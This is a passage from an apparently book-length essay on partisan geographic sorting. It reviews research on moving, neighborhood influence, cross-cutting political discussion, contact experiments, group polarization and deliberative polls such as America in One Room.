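| Source of change | Counties growing more Democratic | Counties growing more Republican | Tracts growing more Democratic | Tracts growing more Republican |
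|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 12.0% | 14.1% | 22.6% | 23.3% |
| Young new voters and deaths | 46.9% | 17.6% | 39.5% | 15.2% |
| Other adults joining or leaving the rolls | 41.5% | 19.6% | 31.3% | 33.7% |
| Switches between the two parties | −5.5% | 39.6% | 0.4% | 23.2% |
| Switches to or from independent | 5.2% | 9.0% | 6.2% | 4.6% |

In counties growing more Democratic, young new voters contributed more to the shift than deaths did. New voters aged 25 or under were 11.9 percentage points more Democratic than the electorate they joined, while the voters who died were about as Democratic as the electorate. Deaths contributed more in counties growing more Republican, where the voters who died were 5.5 points more Democratic than the electorate and the young new voters were only 2.8 points more Republican. By the study's counts, deaths account for nearly two-thirds of the two groups' combined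 effect in those counties.

Party switching was rare even where it mattered most. In counties growing more Republican, switches between the parties equaled only 2.9 percent of the initial electorate, but most went in the same direction. White voters accounted for almost all of the effect.

Millions of people moved, but the political effects of arrivals and departures partly canceled out. In the counties growing more Republican, people who moved in were 10.9 points more Republican than the existing electorate. But those who left were also 5.4 points more Republican than average, which offset almost half of the arrivals' effect.

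The method overstates the role of moving in one respect, because it counts anyone who both moved and changed party as a mover. It understates that role in another, because someone who leaves a small town at 20 and first registers in a city counts as a new voter. It also misses older moves. If a family left Camden for Cherry Hill in 1960 and a grandchild registered there in 2012, the grandchild counts as a new voter. The study therefore explains changes over about a decade, not how the parties originally came to live apart.

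Moving was also becoming more important, and its share reached 22 percent between 2016 and 2020 in the counties growing more Democratic. Brown and colleagues therefore overstate this point in the abstract on NBER's website, where they write that segregation "has not been driven by residential mobility". The wording in the September 2025 text, "not been driven primarily", fits the figures better.

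### Why people move

Mummolo and Nall (2017) confirmed with two survey experiments in *Why Partisans Do Not Sort* that many people would like neighbors who share their politics. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to prefer places that were Democratic, dense and racially diverse. But when Mummolo and Nall compared these preferences with where people had moved, they found that partisans were not, on average, moving to more politically distinct places. Voters in both parties put the same concerns first when they chose a home, and few could satisfy both those concerns and their political preferences.

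The Week's *A nation moving apart* reports a similar gap between wishes and moves. About 40 percent of people say they might move for political reasons, but 84 percent of those who moved in 2022 gave jobs, housing or family as the reason. Politics may still have influenced some of these moves, since a family that moves for housing also has to choose a neighborhood.

Martin and Webster studied those choices using voter registration records. Movers tended to end up in places that suited their party, but they seemed to choose them for nonpolitical features that Democrats and Republicans value differently, such as density, rather than to find political allies. This is the process Bishop described. Martin and Webster then simulated its long-run effects and found that the partisan bias in people's moves was only about a fifth of what would be needed to sustain the current geographic divisions.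 They concluded that places must also influence their residents' politics.

Local moves may be a better place to look for political motives than long-distance ones. Gimpel, Newton and Reeves point out in *Short-Haul Moves and the Political Geography of Partisanship* (2025) that many more people move within a metropolitan area each year than between regions. Local movers can keep their jobs and friends, but they have fewer places to choose from and may not find a more compatible neighborhood nearby. The importance of local moves fits the table above, where moving accounts for a larger share of the change among tracts than among counties.

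The case against exit depends less on why people move than on the sorting that results. A Democrat who leaves a town for a city's restaurants shifts the town's partisan balance as much as one who leaves to escape Republicans. But motive does matter for Tiebout's theory and for Somin's defense of moving as a political choice, and these records show little sign that voters choose a place for its rules.

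### Whether places change people

If people adopt the politics of those around them, a few moves could have large effects. A few arrivals might change which party holds the majority in a town. Some longtime residents might then switch to that party, and their children might register with it. The decomposition would count only the arrivals as moving. But to test for conformity, researchers have to deal with the selection problem.

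According to the political scientist Jacob Brown in the Colloquy Podcast's *How Your Neighbors Shape Your Politics*, Ricardo Perez-Truglia compared people who moved just before an election season with people who moved just after it. Both groups chose similar destinations, but only the first lived there during the campaign. Donations to Democrats rose when people moved to more Democratic areas. This shows that like-minded surroundings can make existing supporters more active, which is different from changing anyone's mind.

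In *Does Context Outweigh Individual Characteristics in Driving Voting Behavior?* (2022), Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons tracked the turnout and party affiliation of voters who moved across state and county lines. A mover's behavior would shift by the full gap between two states if that gap came entirely from the places, and wouldn't change if it came entirely from the people. Cantoni and Pons estimate that place accounts for about 37 percent of the differences in turnout between states, and for a slightly smaller share of the differences in party affiliation. "Place" covers everything that changes at the border, including voting rules, local media and campaigns, so these estimates include more than the influence of neighbors.

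Brown's own study comes closer to isolating the influence of neighbors. He tracked voters between presidential elections and found that they became slightly more likely to switch to the Republican Party when their nearest neighbors became more Republican, and likewise for Democrats. In a survey, people could usually tell which party was more common around them, and those in the local minority were less comfortable putting up a yard sign. Brown suspects that people absorb local norms without anyone pressing them to conform. He acknowledges that other things that affect residents' views may change along with a neighborhood's politics.

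Young people may be more susceptible to the political influence of where they live. Brown and colleagues cite two studies in which the place where children grew up shaped their later political behavior. If so, today's separation will partly carry over to the next generation of voters even if people stop moving.

### How much place explains national polarization

Dislike between the parties has risen sharply since the 1990s, a much larger change than any in where their voters live. The proposed link between the two, political talk among neighbors, is also in doubt. The Wilson Quarterly (2012), citing Abrams and Fiorina's article, reports that 84 percent of people in one survey never or rarely talked about politics with others in their community, so neighbors have little chance to make each other more or less extreme. Living among opponents might not reduce the dislike either. *Partisan Communities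 and Affective Polarization* points out that people surrounded by the other party have to live under its norms and policies, which could make them like it less.

Changes in national politics probably caused much of the geographic divide between Democrats and Republicans. Over several decades, liberals have gathered in the Democratic Party and conservatives in the Republican Party, though Abrams and Fiorina note that the overall spread of public opinion did not change. Young, nonwhite and college-educated people were already concentrated in certain places, which became more Democratic as these groups increasingly supported the party. Older white voters elsewhere moved toward the Republicans. Brown interprets the recent rise in partisan segregation mainly as voters finding the party that represents them. He adds that Republican gains among young and nonwhite voters in 2024 could slow or reverse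 it, depending on where those voters live.

Geographic separation can still affect politics without changing anyone's opinions. Brown points out that balanced electoral districts are harder to draw when one party's voters live close together, and that a city and its suburbs may struggle to agree on public transit if they elect opposing parties. Both problems arise whether the voters moved to their present homes or were born there.

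## Surveys of political discussion and participation

Surveys can show who talks with political opponents, while voter records show only who lives near them. The political scientist Diana Mutz argued in *Hearing the Other Side* (2006) that people who talk with opponents know more of the reasons behind opposing views and are more tolerant, but participate less in politics. If she is right, like-minded communities may be politically active but bad at deliberating.

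### How Mutz measured disagreement

In the fall of 1996, interviewers telephoned a national sample of Americans and asked each person to name up to three people with whom they discussed politics. The 780 respondents described more than 1,700 discussion partners by answering five questions about each, including which party and candidate the partner favored and how often the two disagreed. Mutz combined the answers into a score for cross-cutting exposure, meaning contact with political views that differ from one's own. The score gave more weight to partners with whom the respondent often talked politics.

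In *Cross-Cutting Social Networks* (2002), Mutz linked exposure to opposing political views to greater tolerance and supported the link with a laboratory experiment. Survey respondents gave reasons for their own opinions and reasons other people might have for the opposite ones, and coders counted the legitimate reasons on each side. To measure tolerance, interviewers asked whether respondents would uphold the civil liberties of political groups they disliked.

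According to the blog Overcoming Bias's summary of the 2006 book, only 34 percent of Americans regularly talked with someone they thought disagreed with them politically, and only 23 percent could recall a political conversation with such a person.

### Why disagreement might discourage voting

Mutz (2002), in *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation*, added a survey from the 1992 election, which covered up to five discussion partners and more kinds of political activity. In both surveys, people with more cross-cutting exposure were less likely to vote or to say they would. In the 1992 survey, they also participated less in other ways, such as giving money or putting up a sign, and chose a presidential candidate later. These differences remained after Mutz controlled for political interest and strength of party loyalty.

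She tested two explanations. The first is ambivalence: people who hear good arguments on both sides may find it hard to choose. She measured it with the formula

ambivalence = (|a − 5| + |b − 5|) ÷ 2 − |a − b|

where a and b are a person's ratings of their two favorite candidates and 5 is neutral. Someone who rates both at 9 scores 4, because the feelings are strong and equal. Someone who rates both at 5 is merely indifferent and scores 0, while ratings of 9 and 1 give a score of −4.

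Ambivalent people participated less. But in most of Mutz's comparisons, controlling for ambivalence only slightly weakened the link between disagreement and inactivity, so ambivalence was at best part of the explanation.

The second explanation is that people avoid politics to keep the peace with friends and coworkers. The 1996 interviewers asked whether people were sometimes reluctant to talk about politics because they disliked arguments, feared making enemies or worried about what others would think. Cross-cutting exposure was associated with a markedly lower intention to vote among people who were reluctant for these reasons, but made almost no difference among the rest. Even ambivalence rose with disagreement mainly among people who disliked conflict. Mutz concluded that people withdraw mostly to protect their relationships.

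Voting is secret, however, so a wish to avoid arguments should rarely keep people from voting. Mutz suggests that people who admit to voting will soon be asked whom they voted for, and that some would rather not vote than face that question. This is plausible, but her surveys don't test it directly.

Later research supports the conflict explanation more than the ambivalence explanation. Testa, Hibbing and Ritchie (2014) found in three surveys that the effects of disagreement depended strongly on how people felt about conflict. Those feelings were only weakly related to how much disagreement people encountered, so people who dislike arguments don't seem to avoid them very well. Robison and colleagues (2018) found no sign in national data that disagreement among a person's contacts weakens that person's attitudes. One might expect such weakening if disagreement made people ambivalent.

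### The dilemma for exit

Suppose Highfield is mostly Democratic and Lowfield mostly Republican, and a Republican moves from Highfield to Lowfield. On Mutz's account, she becomes more likely to vote and to work for a candidate, because her new friends encourage her and she risks less by speaking up. She also hears fewer of the reasons Democrats have for their views. If many people make such moves, both towns may end up with active citizens who don't understand why anyone votes for the other party.

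This complicates Hirschman's worry that exit weakens voice. A school or town may lose its best critics when people leave, but those critics may speak up more in a place where their neighbors agree with them.

A defender of exit could reply that towns whose residents agree have less need to deliberate. This reply holds for questions each town can settle for itself. But Highfield and Lowfield still elect the same national government, and voters on the losing side have to live with the result.

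Mutz cites a study of Weimar Germany as a warning about participation without mixing. Germans belonged to many clubs and associations, but these mostly organized people within their own social groups. Hitler drew support from these active, homogeneous groups rather than from isolated people. The case is extreme, and the clubs were only one of Germany's problems, but it shows that high participation isn't always a sign of a healthy democracy.

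The people best able to leave may also hear the least disagreement. In 1996, men and people with higher incomes and more education had less cross-cutting exposure, which Mutz attributes to their greater control over where they spend their time and with whom. The evidence is mixed, since she reported in her 2002 article on participation that exposure was unrelated to standard demographic characteristics.

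### Disagreement at work

People choose friends partly because they get along, but seldom choose a job for their coworkers' politics. In *The Workplace as a Context for Cross-Cutting Political Discourse* (2006), Mutz and Jeffery Mondak used five surveys and found that the workplace was the setting best suited to conversation across political lines. People discussed politics with many coworkers, who were more likely to disagree with them than were the people they talked to elsewhere.

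This matters for exit because most people who move to a like-minded suburb still go to work, where they may keep hearing from political opponents if the office stays mixed. *Hearing the Other Side Revisited* examines a similar case, in which people have like-minded close friends and relatives but also discuss politics with opponents. It treats the two kinds of contact as together supporting deliberation and participation.

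Workplaces can become less politically mixed, though. Coworkers already resemble each other politically to some extent, mainly because of where they live and what they do. Early findings described in the University of Michigan's *What our workplaces reveal about political division* suggest that promotions may depend partly on whether employees share their leaders' politics. If this holds up, employees in a company's political minority would have a reason to leave or keep quiet.

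### Testing the tradeoff

The claim that disagreement discourages participation has not held up well across studies. *A meta-analysis of the effects of cross-cutting exposure on political participation* (Matthes, Knoll and colleagues, 2019) combined 48 studies with more than 70,000 participants. The average correlation between exposure to disagreement and participation was 0.002, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.05. Even a correlation of −0.04 would mean that exposure accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in participation.

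An average effect of zero could result from negative effects in some settings and positive ones in others. Matthes and colleagues looked for such differences and found that the result was not explained by the topic or source of the disagreement, the kind of participation, or the research method.

Researchers also define political disagreement in different ways, and estimates of how much of it Americans encounter depend heavily on the definition and measure used. If two Democrats argue every week about immigration, a survey that asks how often they disagree will record a lot of cross-cutting exposure, while one that compares their parties will record none. Klofstad, Sokhey and McClurg (2013) examined how these choices affect findings in *Disagreeing about Disagreement*.

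In *Disagreement and opposition in social networks*, Lilach Nir traces the mixed findings on turnout to another ambiguity. Some researchers measure opposition to a person's own view and others measure competition between views, and there is no reason to expect both to have the same effect. A Republican whose three discussion partners are all Democrats faces steady opposition, while a Republican who talks with one Democrat and two Republicans hears both sides but has allies. The distinction matters for exit because a lone dissenter who leaves town gives up a very different situation from someone who leaves an evenly divided town.

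### Political conversation in 1996 and 2020

For *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere* (2025), Mutz repeated her 1996 survey before the 2020 election, with nearly identical questions. Americans were still talking to political opponents, though many observers expected that they had stopped. The average number of political discussion partners rose from 1.66 to 2.01, and the share of people with none fell from 24 to 13 percent. Nearly all the growth came from like-minded partners, while the number of opposing partners barely changed and the number of politically neutral ones fell.

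Tolerance fell by about 9 percent from its 1996 level. People could give many more reasons for their own positions than before, but hardly any more for opposing ones, and the gap between the two more than doubled. Turnout rose from 52 percent in the first presidential election to over 66 percent in the second.

These results led Mutz to revise her argument. When she counted like-minded and opposing discussion partners separately, people with more like-minded partners were less tolerant and more likely to vote. The number of opposing partners was much less strongly related to either. She now thinks her earlier emphasis on opponents was misplaced, and that the balance between the two kinds of conversation is what matters.

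This version of the tradeoff fits the meta-analysis better. Talking with allies encourages people to vote, while talking with opponents may do little to discourage them. Under this version, someone who exits to a like-minded town could become less tolerant even if they still talk to all the same opponents, because they have gained so many allies.

The survey also weakens the claim that political sorting has cut Americans off from the other side. Partisan segregation rose between 2008 and 2020, yet people named about as many discussion partners from the other side in 2020 as in 1996. Mutz suspects that most conversations with opponents happen by accident rather than by choice, and that some are unavoidable.

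Some of the change may come from how people see their friends. If Americans now infer someone's politics from their choice of car or coffee, as Mutz suggests, they may assign a side to a discussion partner they once considered neutral. The three-name limit could also hide opponents, because respondents named the people they talked with most. Someone with three close allies might never have mentioned an uncle who disagreed with them. Only 2 percent of the partners named in 2020 came from social media or other online sources, although the interviewers had made clear that such people counted. The survey is therefore much more informative about conversation than about what people read online.

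### Trust and duty in homogeneous places

Researchers have also studied whether homogeneous communities are more trusting and public-spirited. The best-known study, *E Pluribus Unum* by the political scientist Robert Putnam (2007), concerns ethnic rather than political diversity. It used a survey of about 30,000 Americans and found that people in diverse neighborhoods trusted others less, including people of their own race, and had fewer friends. Putnam described them as "hunkering down", though he expected diversity to bring large benefits in the long run.

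According to Harvard's Weatherhead Center, Putnam also found that people in diverse places volunteered less, gave less to charity and were less likely to register to vote, but agitated more for social reform. In a reply recounted in The Wilson Quarterly (2008), the political scientist James Q. Wilson said that people naturally participate more when their neighbors share their values. His point gives defenders of exit some support, as long as Putnam's comparison really shows an effect of diversity.

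Maria Abascal and Delia Baldassarri reanalyzed Putnam's data in 2015 and concluded that diversity mostly doesn't reduce trust. Suppose half of white residents and 30 percent of Black residents say that most people can be trusted, wherever they live. Then 48 percent of residents will be trusting in a town that is 90 percent white and 10 percent Black, but only 40 percent will be in an evenly mixed town, even though diversity hasn't made anyone less trusting. Abascal and Baldassarri found that such differences between racial groups, together with poverty and how often residents moved, explained trust better than diversity did. Only white respondents were less trusting when they lived among more people of other races.

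In a 2020 review of 87 studies, Peter Thisted Dinesen, Merlin Schaeffer and Kim Mannemar Sønderskov found a modest negative link between ethnic diversity and trust, strongest for trust in neighbors. The effect is probably real in some places and too small to justify much separation.

In *Why We Vote* (2006), David Campbell argued that people in politically divided places vote to protect their interests, while people in like-minded places vote because their community treats voting as a duty. Either motive can produce high turnout, so if he is right, sorting may change why people vote more than how many vote.

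### Why these surveys can't settle cause and effect

Talking with allies might make people less tolerant, but intolerant people might also seek out allies. The direction of causation is also unclear for participation, since someone who volunteers for a campaign will make like-minded friends there. Mutz points out that casting a vote doesn't introduce anyone to new friends, so this explanation is less convincing for voting. A third factor could still affect both voting and the choice of friends. Mutz tried to correct for this statistically and found little sign of it, but the test was inconclusive because she had only weak predictors of who encounters disagreement.

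The surveys also rely on people to report their friends' politics correctly. For the 1992 survey, researchers asked the discussion partners which candidate they preferred, and 78 percent of respondents' answers proved right. Another 12 percent overstated the agreement. Mutz prefers to use respondents' perceptions, because a view that a friend never expresses can't influence anyone. But if tolerant people are quicker to notice or admit that a friend disagrees with them, the surveys will show a link between disagreement and tolerance even if conversation has no effect.

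The choice of method seems to matter in research on polarization too. Conference notes on snurb.info describe an unfinished review of studies published since 2010. Of these studies, 31 percent found that cross-cutting exposure directly reduced polarization, and most of those relied on surveys taken at a single time. Another 42 percent found no direct effect, and these mainly used experiments, computational analyses or surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly. One likely reason for the difference is that people with political opponents among their friends were less hostile to begin with.

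Mutz's comparison of 1996 with 2020 doesn't settle the direction of causation, because she surveyed different people each time and much else in American politics had changed. She acknowledges this and argues that the tension between participation and tolerance matters whichever causes the other. But the direction is crucial to the case against exit, because if intolerant people gather in like-minded towns but the towns don't make them less tolerant, stopping them from moving would leave them just as intolerant.

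## Experiments on contact and group discussion

Mutz's surveys did not establish cause and effect, but experiments can, because the researcher decides who meets whom. Some experiments bring members of divided groups together to see whether prejudice falls. Others gather people who already agree to see whether discussion makes them more extreme.

### The contact hypothesis

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that contact between groups reduces prejudice when the groups have equal status, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of authorities, law or custom. He drew on studies in which desegregated housing and workplaces seemed to make white Americans less prejudiced. He thought merely crossing paths would do little to reduce prejudice, and warned that without deeper engagement, "the more contact the more trouble".

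If Allport was right, groups that live apart lose chances to overcome their dislike of each other. But a mixed town doesn't automatically provide those chances, since its groups may rarely cooperate as equals.

Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies of the contact hypothesis in *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (2006). In 94 percent of their samples, people who had more contact with a group were less prejudiced against it. The average correlation was −0.215, so contact accounted for less than 5 percent of the variation in prejudice. The link appeared even where Allport's conditions were missing, and it extended to the whole group, not just the members people had met.

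Pettigrew and Tropp thought the claim that contact generally reduces prejudice needed little further proof, although 71 percent of the studies they reviewed were surveys and only 5 percent were experiments. Surveys face the selection problem because tolerant people may seek more contact. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, therefore looked for studies that assigned face-to-face contact at random and measured the results at least a day after it began, and found 27.

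Prejudice fell in 24 of the 27 analyzable comparisons, by an average of 0.39 standard deviations. The average was only 0.25 for prejudice about race, ethnicity, religion or immigration, while contact with disabled people had much larger effects. Bigger studies also found smaller effects, which suggests that some small studies with disappointing results were never published. The average was practically zero (0.016) in the three studies whose researchers had registered their analysis plans in advance, and 0.451 in the others. Three studies are too few to show that contact doesn't work, but the gap is a reason to distrust the larger figure.

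The review also found no experiment on racial or ethnic contact that included anyone over 25, although people over that age make most decisions about where families live. None of the 27 studies varied Allport's conditions to find out which ones matter.

One of the three preregistered studies took place in northern Nigeria, where Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren offered low-income Christian and Muslim men 16 weeks of computer training and randomly assigned them to mixed or single-religion classes. Prejudice didn't change, but men from the mixed classes discriminated less than men from the single-religion classes in games played for real money. This difference arose because the single-religion classes made their members discriminate more than men who took no class. If the same is true elsewhere, some of the apparent benefit of mixing comes from avoiding the harm caused by separation.

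### Teammates, opponents and strangers

The soccer leagues in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa 2020) came close to meeting all of Allport's conditions. In 2014 the Islamic State displaced about 100,000 Christians to Iraqi Kurdistan, and many of them believed their Muslim neighbors had helped it. Mousa recruited 42 Christian amateur teams in two northern cities for two-month leagues and gave each team three extra players. A random draw decided whether a team's newcomers were Muslims or fellow Christians. The Muslim players had also fled the Islamic State, which probably made them easier to accept.

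Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely than other Christians to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize. They were 13 points more likely to say they would join a mixed team the next season, and six months later they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims every week.

The effects were hard to find off the field. Mousa gave every player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul, 40 minutes away by car, and invited them all to a mixed dinner. Playing with Muslims made no detectable difference to whether players went to the restaurant or the dinner. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because driving to Mosul takes more time and courage than voting for a prize. But the players also became no more comfortable with having Muslim neighbors, the attitude that matters most for where people live.

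Matt Lowe's *Types of Contact* (2021) finds that the effects of contact between castes depend on whether people cooperate or compete. Lowe organized cricket leagues for young men of different castes in rural India. He put some in mixed teams and others in single-caste teams, and also varied at random which castes they played against. Men who had teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines and showed less favoritism toward their own caste. They also traded more efficiently when Lowe gave them goods that they could exchange at a profit. Playing against other castes generally reduced both friendships and efficient trade. Even so, the leagues as a whole brought the castes closer.

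Lowe's result supports the argument that exit can reduce hostility by ending fights over a single rule, because groups in such a fight are more like opponents than teammates. Critics can answer that the same neighbors may also coach a team or run a school fair together, and that exit ends that cooperation too.

Many people in mixed places never play a game together. Ryan Enos tested what happens when people only see and hear strangers. According to Green's *Attitudes Towards Immigrants Among Boston-area Commuters*, Enos chose two rush-hour trains at each of nine suburban stations and randomly picked one of the two. For ten working days, he paid pairs of native Spanish speakers to wait on the platform for that train, but gave them no instruction to talk to anyone. The surrounding suburbs were mostly white, and on average 4.4 percent of their residents were Hispanic.

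Commuters on the selected trains became more likely to favor reducing immigration and less willing to let undocumented immigrants without criminal records stay. The shift was stronger among people who waited on the platform than in the full sample, which included those who stayed in their cars. It was weaker after ten days than after three, and Enos suggests that commuters were getting used to the newcomers.

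This trial tested exposure rather than contact in Allport's sense, but exposure is what residents usually experience when newcomers first arrive in a neighborhood. Residents who can move may leave during the early hostility, before it fades. Schelling's tipping model would then describe a reaction that might have passed if people had stayed.

### Conversations between partisans

Religion and caste are harder to leave than a political party, so partisan dislike might be easier to shift. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls of about 12 minutes and asked them to describe their perfect day. Only some of the 478 participants knew that their partner supported the other party.

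Afterwards, those who had known their partner's party felt 9 degrees warmer toward the other party's voters, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who hadn't. Santoro and Broockman calculated that a change of that size would undo more than two decades of rising dislike. Three months later the difference had disappeared.

A second experiment, with 338 people, repeated the perfect-day calls and got a similar result. But when partners talked about what they liked in their own party or disliked in the other, the calls had no detectable effect on warmth. People who discussed their own party's strengths felt less listened to. Warmer feelings also did little to strengthen democratic attitudes, such as willingness to vote against a candidate of one's own party who had violated democratic norms.

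Other experiments differ in how long such effects lasted. Levendusky and Stecula (2021), in *We Need to Talk*, found that discussions between Democrats and Republicans reduced hostility for at least a week. Their participants had also read and discussed an article about how much the parties have in common, so the conversation alone may not explain the improvement. CIVICA's *Bridging the divide* describes an experiment in which the effect of one conversation lasted three months. Participants had expected to feel uncomfortable talking to an opponent, but they enjoyed it as much as talking to someone from their own party.

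Surprise may be part of why some conversations reduce polarization. In a 2026 experiment, 1,983 American adults talked with a chatbot presented as a Democrat or a Republican. Polarization fell when the chatbot shared the participant's party but disagreed with them, or belonged to the other party but agreed. A like-minded town has few supporters of the other party, but its residents can still meet allies who disagree with them on particular issues.

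Longer programs don't always do better. *Building Social Cohesion Through Intergroup Contact* evaluated the National Citizen Service, a large British program that brings teenagers from different backgrounds together. It found no evidence that the program directly improved relations between groups, although another evaluation had found a small improvement four to six months after the program.

### When people who agree talk it over

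Exit also lets people spend more time with others like themselves. Sunstein (2009) warns that groups of like-minded people talking among themselves are often "a breeding ground for extreme movements". He attributes this to group polarization, the tendency of group members to hold a more extreme version of the view they leaned toward before discussion. When two opposed groups each shift this way, they move further apart.

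Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested this with 63 residents of two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. The researchers turned away volunteers whose politics didn't fit their city's reputation. Each participant privately rated three proposals from 1 (strong disagreement) to 10 (strong agreement). Participants then discussed the proposals in small groups from their own city, tried to agree on an answer, and privately rated them again. The table gives the average ratings.

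| Proposal | Boulder before | Boulder after | Colorado Springs before | Colorado Springs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International treaty on global warming | 9.19 | 9.44 | 5.13 | 2.97 |
| Affirmative action by employers | 5.81 | 6.38 | 2.84 | 1.61 |
| Civil unions for same-sex couples | 9.22 | 9.69 | 2.48 | 2.19 |

All six averages moved outward. Averaged over the three proposals, the gap between the cities grew by more than a third, from 4.6 to 6.2 points. The largest change was on the climate treaty in Colorado Springs, where people began near the middle of the scale and ended firmly opposed. Boulder's residents had started above 9 on two of the proposals, so they had little room to move on those.

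Opinions also became more alike within each group. This is a separate effect, since a group can converge on its old average. Together, the two changes left moderates in both cities with fewer people nearby who shared their position.

The experiment was small and had no comparison group that filled in the ratings twice without talking. Still, people with extreme scores tend to score closer to the middle when asked again, so repeating the survey alone would probably have moved the averages toward the middle. A bigger limitation is that nobody talked in mixed groups, so the results can't separate the effect of talking with like-minded people from the effect of discussing politics at all.

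### Why agreement hardens

Psychologists offer two main explanations for group polarization. One is that people hear a lopsided set of arguments. Suppose six people each know two arguments against a treaty and one in favor. If the arguments against it are all different but everyone has the same one in favor, then after talking they will each know 12 arguments against it and one in favor. This explanation predicts no shift if everyone already knows the same arguments.

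The other explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves, and to have others see them, as holding the views that their group admires. Someone in Colorado Springs who thought of himself as firmly conservative may have discovered that the others at his table were more conservative, and taken a firmer position himself. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), a later article on the Colorado groups, stresses that even anonymous opinions became more extreme and more uniform, which suggests that people did not adjust only for show. Comparison with others may still have changed what they sincerely thought.

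A group can also polarize because its members treat repetition as evidence. Glaeser and Sunstein (2009), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, argue that people give too much weight to what others in their group tell them. Suppose six friends have read the same article, which makes a claim twice as likely to be true as false. Their combined evidence is still one article, so the odds should remain 2 to 1. If each friend treats the other five opinions as independent evidence, the odds become

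2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 to 1.

How much harm polarization does depends on which explanation is right. People who change position after hearing good new arguments may be better informed than before, and the problem, if there is one, is that nobody in the group knew the other relevant arguments. It is a mistake, however, to count one article as six pieces of evidence because six people repeat it. In a politically sorted town, missing arguments call for outside information, but more information from a shared source would make the double counting worse.

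### Rules, moderators and the defense of enclaves

Enclave deliberation is political theorists' term for discussion among people who already agree. In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), Grönlund, Herne and Setälä asked whether it must lead to extremism. In Finland in 2012, they surveyed a random sample of citizens about immigration and invited those with permissive or restrictive views to take part. They randomly assigned participants to like-minded or mixed groups. The groups had moderators and rules about giving reasons and respecting others' views.

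People who opposed immigration became more tolerant even in groups made up entirely of opponents, where group polarization would have made them less tolerant. Participants in like-minded groups also learned about as much as those in mixed groups.

Grönlund and colleagues credit the norms of deliberation, but every group in their experiment had rules and a moderator, so they couldn't compare enclaves with and without them. Researchers later made that comparison in Finland with 187 Finnish speakers who discussed the status of the Swedish language. They sorted participants by opinion and gave only some groups rules and a moderator. Opinions tended to become more extreme in the unmoderated groups, while moderated discussion reduced that tendency.

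The Finnish results weaken the claim that like-minded company is harmful in itself, but they are less reassuring about like-minded towns. Neighbors talk without a moderator, so their conversations are probably more like those in Colorado.

Some theorists defend enclaves even without such safeguards. In a mixed discussion, people with more status and confidence often speak more, and members of a weaker group may keep their complaints to themselves. When they meet separately, they can learn that others share these complaints, work out what they want and prepare to argue for it. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge wrote in 1994 that a just society needs such protected places. In the conference version of the immigration paper, Gronlund, Herne and Setala cite Karpowitz and colleagues, who similarly defend enclaves as a way to mobilize disadvantaged people.

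Sunstein accepts part of this. Christian (2004), in *Affinity Groups Naturally Slide Into Extremism*, quotes him describing enclave deliberation as both a danger to social stability and "a safeguard against social injustice and unreasonableness". The same process that makes a militia more extreme can make a civil rights movement more determined, so polarization isn't always harmful.

Like Merry's case for voluntary separation, the defense of enclaves applies mainly to disadvantaged groups. It also depends on members eventually taking their arguments to a wider public, and a group that has left for its own town may have no reason to do so.

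### America in One Room

Organized discussion among people who disagree might reduce the polarization that unmoderated discussion among allies can cause. The political scientist James Fishkin has tested this since the 1990s with deliberative polls. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of the public, brings the participants together to discuss the issues with balanced information, and then repeats the survey.

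The best-known American example, America in One Room, gathered more than 500 registered voters from across the country near Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend, they discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. They read briefing materials, talked in small mixed groups with trained moderators, and questioned experts from both sides. A control group stayed at home and answered the same survey questions.

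In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin and colleagues report that Republicans and Democrats moved substantially toward the other party's position. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79 to 40 percent, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62 to 21 percent. Dislike between the parties also dropped sharply.

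In Santoro and Broockman's political calls, by contrast, talking about disagreement had not increased warmth. The calls lasted minutes and had no moderator. They also asked people to defend or attack a whole party, whereas the voters near Dallas discussed specific proposals. Santoro and Broockman chose parties as the topic when they wanted conflict because, they note, ordinary Democrats and Republicans often agree on particular issues.

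Researchers cannot tell which parts of a weekend like this changed participants' answers. New information, the moderators, meals with strangers and the sense of being part of something important could each have had an effect. Participants also knew that the organizers hoped for thoughtful compromise, and some may have answered accordingly. Voters willing to give up a weekend for politics may differ from those who refuse, even if the two groups match on age, race and party.

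*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), by Fishkin and colleagues, reports that about a year later, the participants' voting intentions and reported votes still differed from those of the control group. The article attributes this to greater political engagement, which does not imply that the two parties' supporters still agreed more. If this explanation is right, organized talk across party lines need not discourage people from voting, contrary to what Mutz's original tradeoff would suggest.

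Critics have also worried that the discussions in a deliberative poll might distort opinion. *Deliberative Distortions?* examined whether small groups in 21 such polls became more uniform, became more extreme, or moved toward the views of their more advantaged members. None of these happened routinely or strongly. Views within groups became slightly more alike on average, but if anything the groups moved slightly toward the middle. Political discussion therefore does not inevitably make groups more extreme, at least when they are mixed and moderated.

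### From a weekend to a lifetime

After all these experiments, participants returned to their everyday surroundings. Santoro and Broockman had expected this to make the warmth from their calls fade, because those surroundings had produced the dislike. If that is why it faded, everyday surroundings keep hostility going, which partly supports the critics of exit. But the effect of a pleasant 12-minute conversation might fade in any surroundings. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to compare how quickly the effect fades in mixed towns and in like-minded ones.

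The people who most want to live apart are probably also the least likely to join these experiments. Of the 7,756 people who completed the screening survey for Santoro and Broockman's first experiment, 478 had a conversation. Some of the rest were ineligible or had technical trouble, but people who strongly dislike the other party were also free to drop out.

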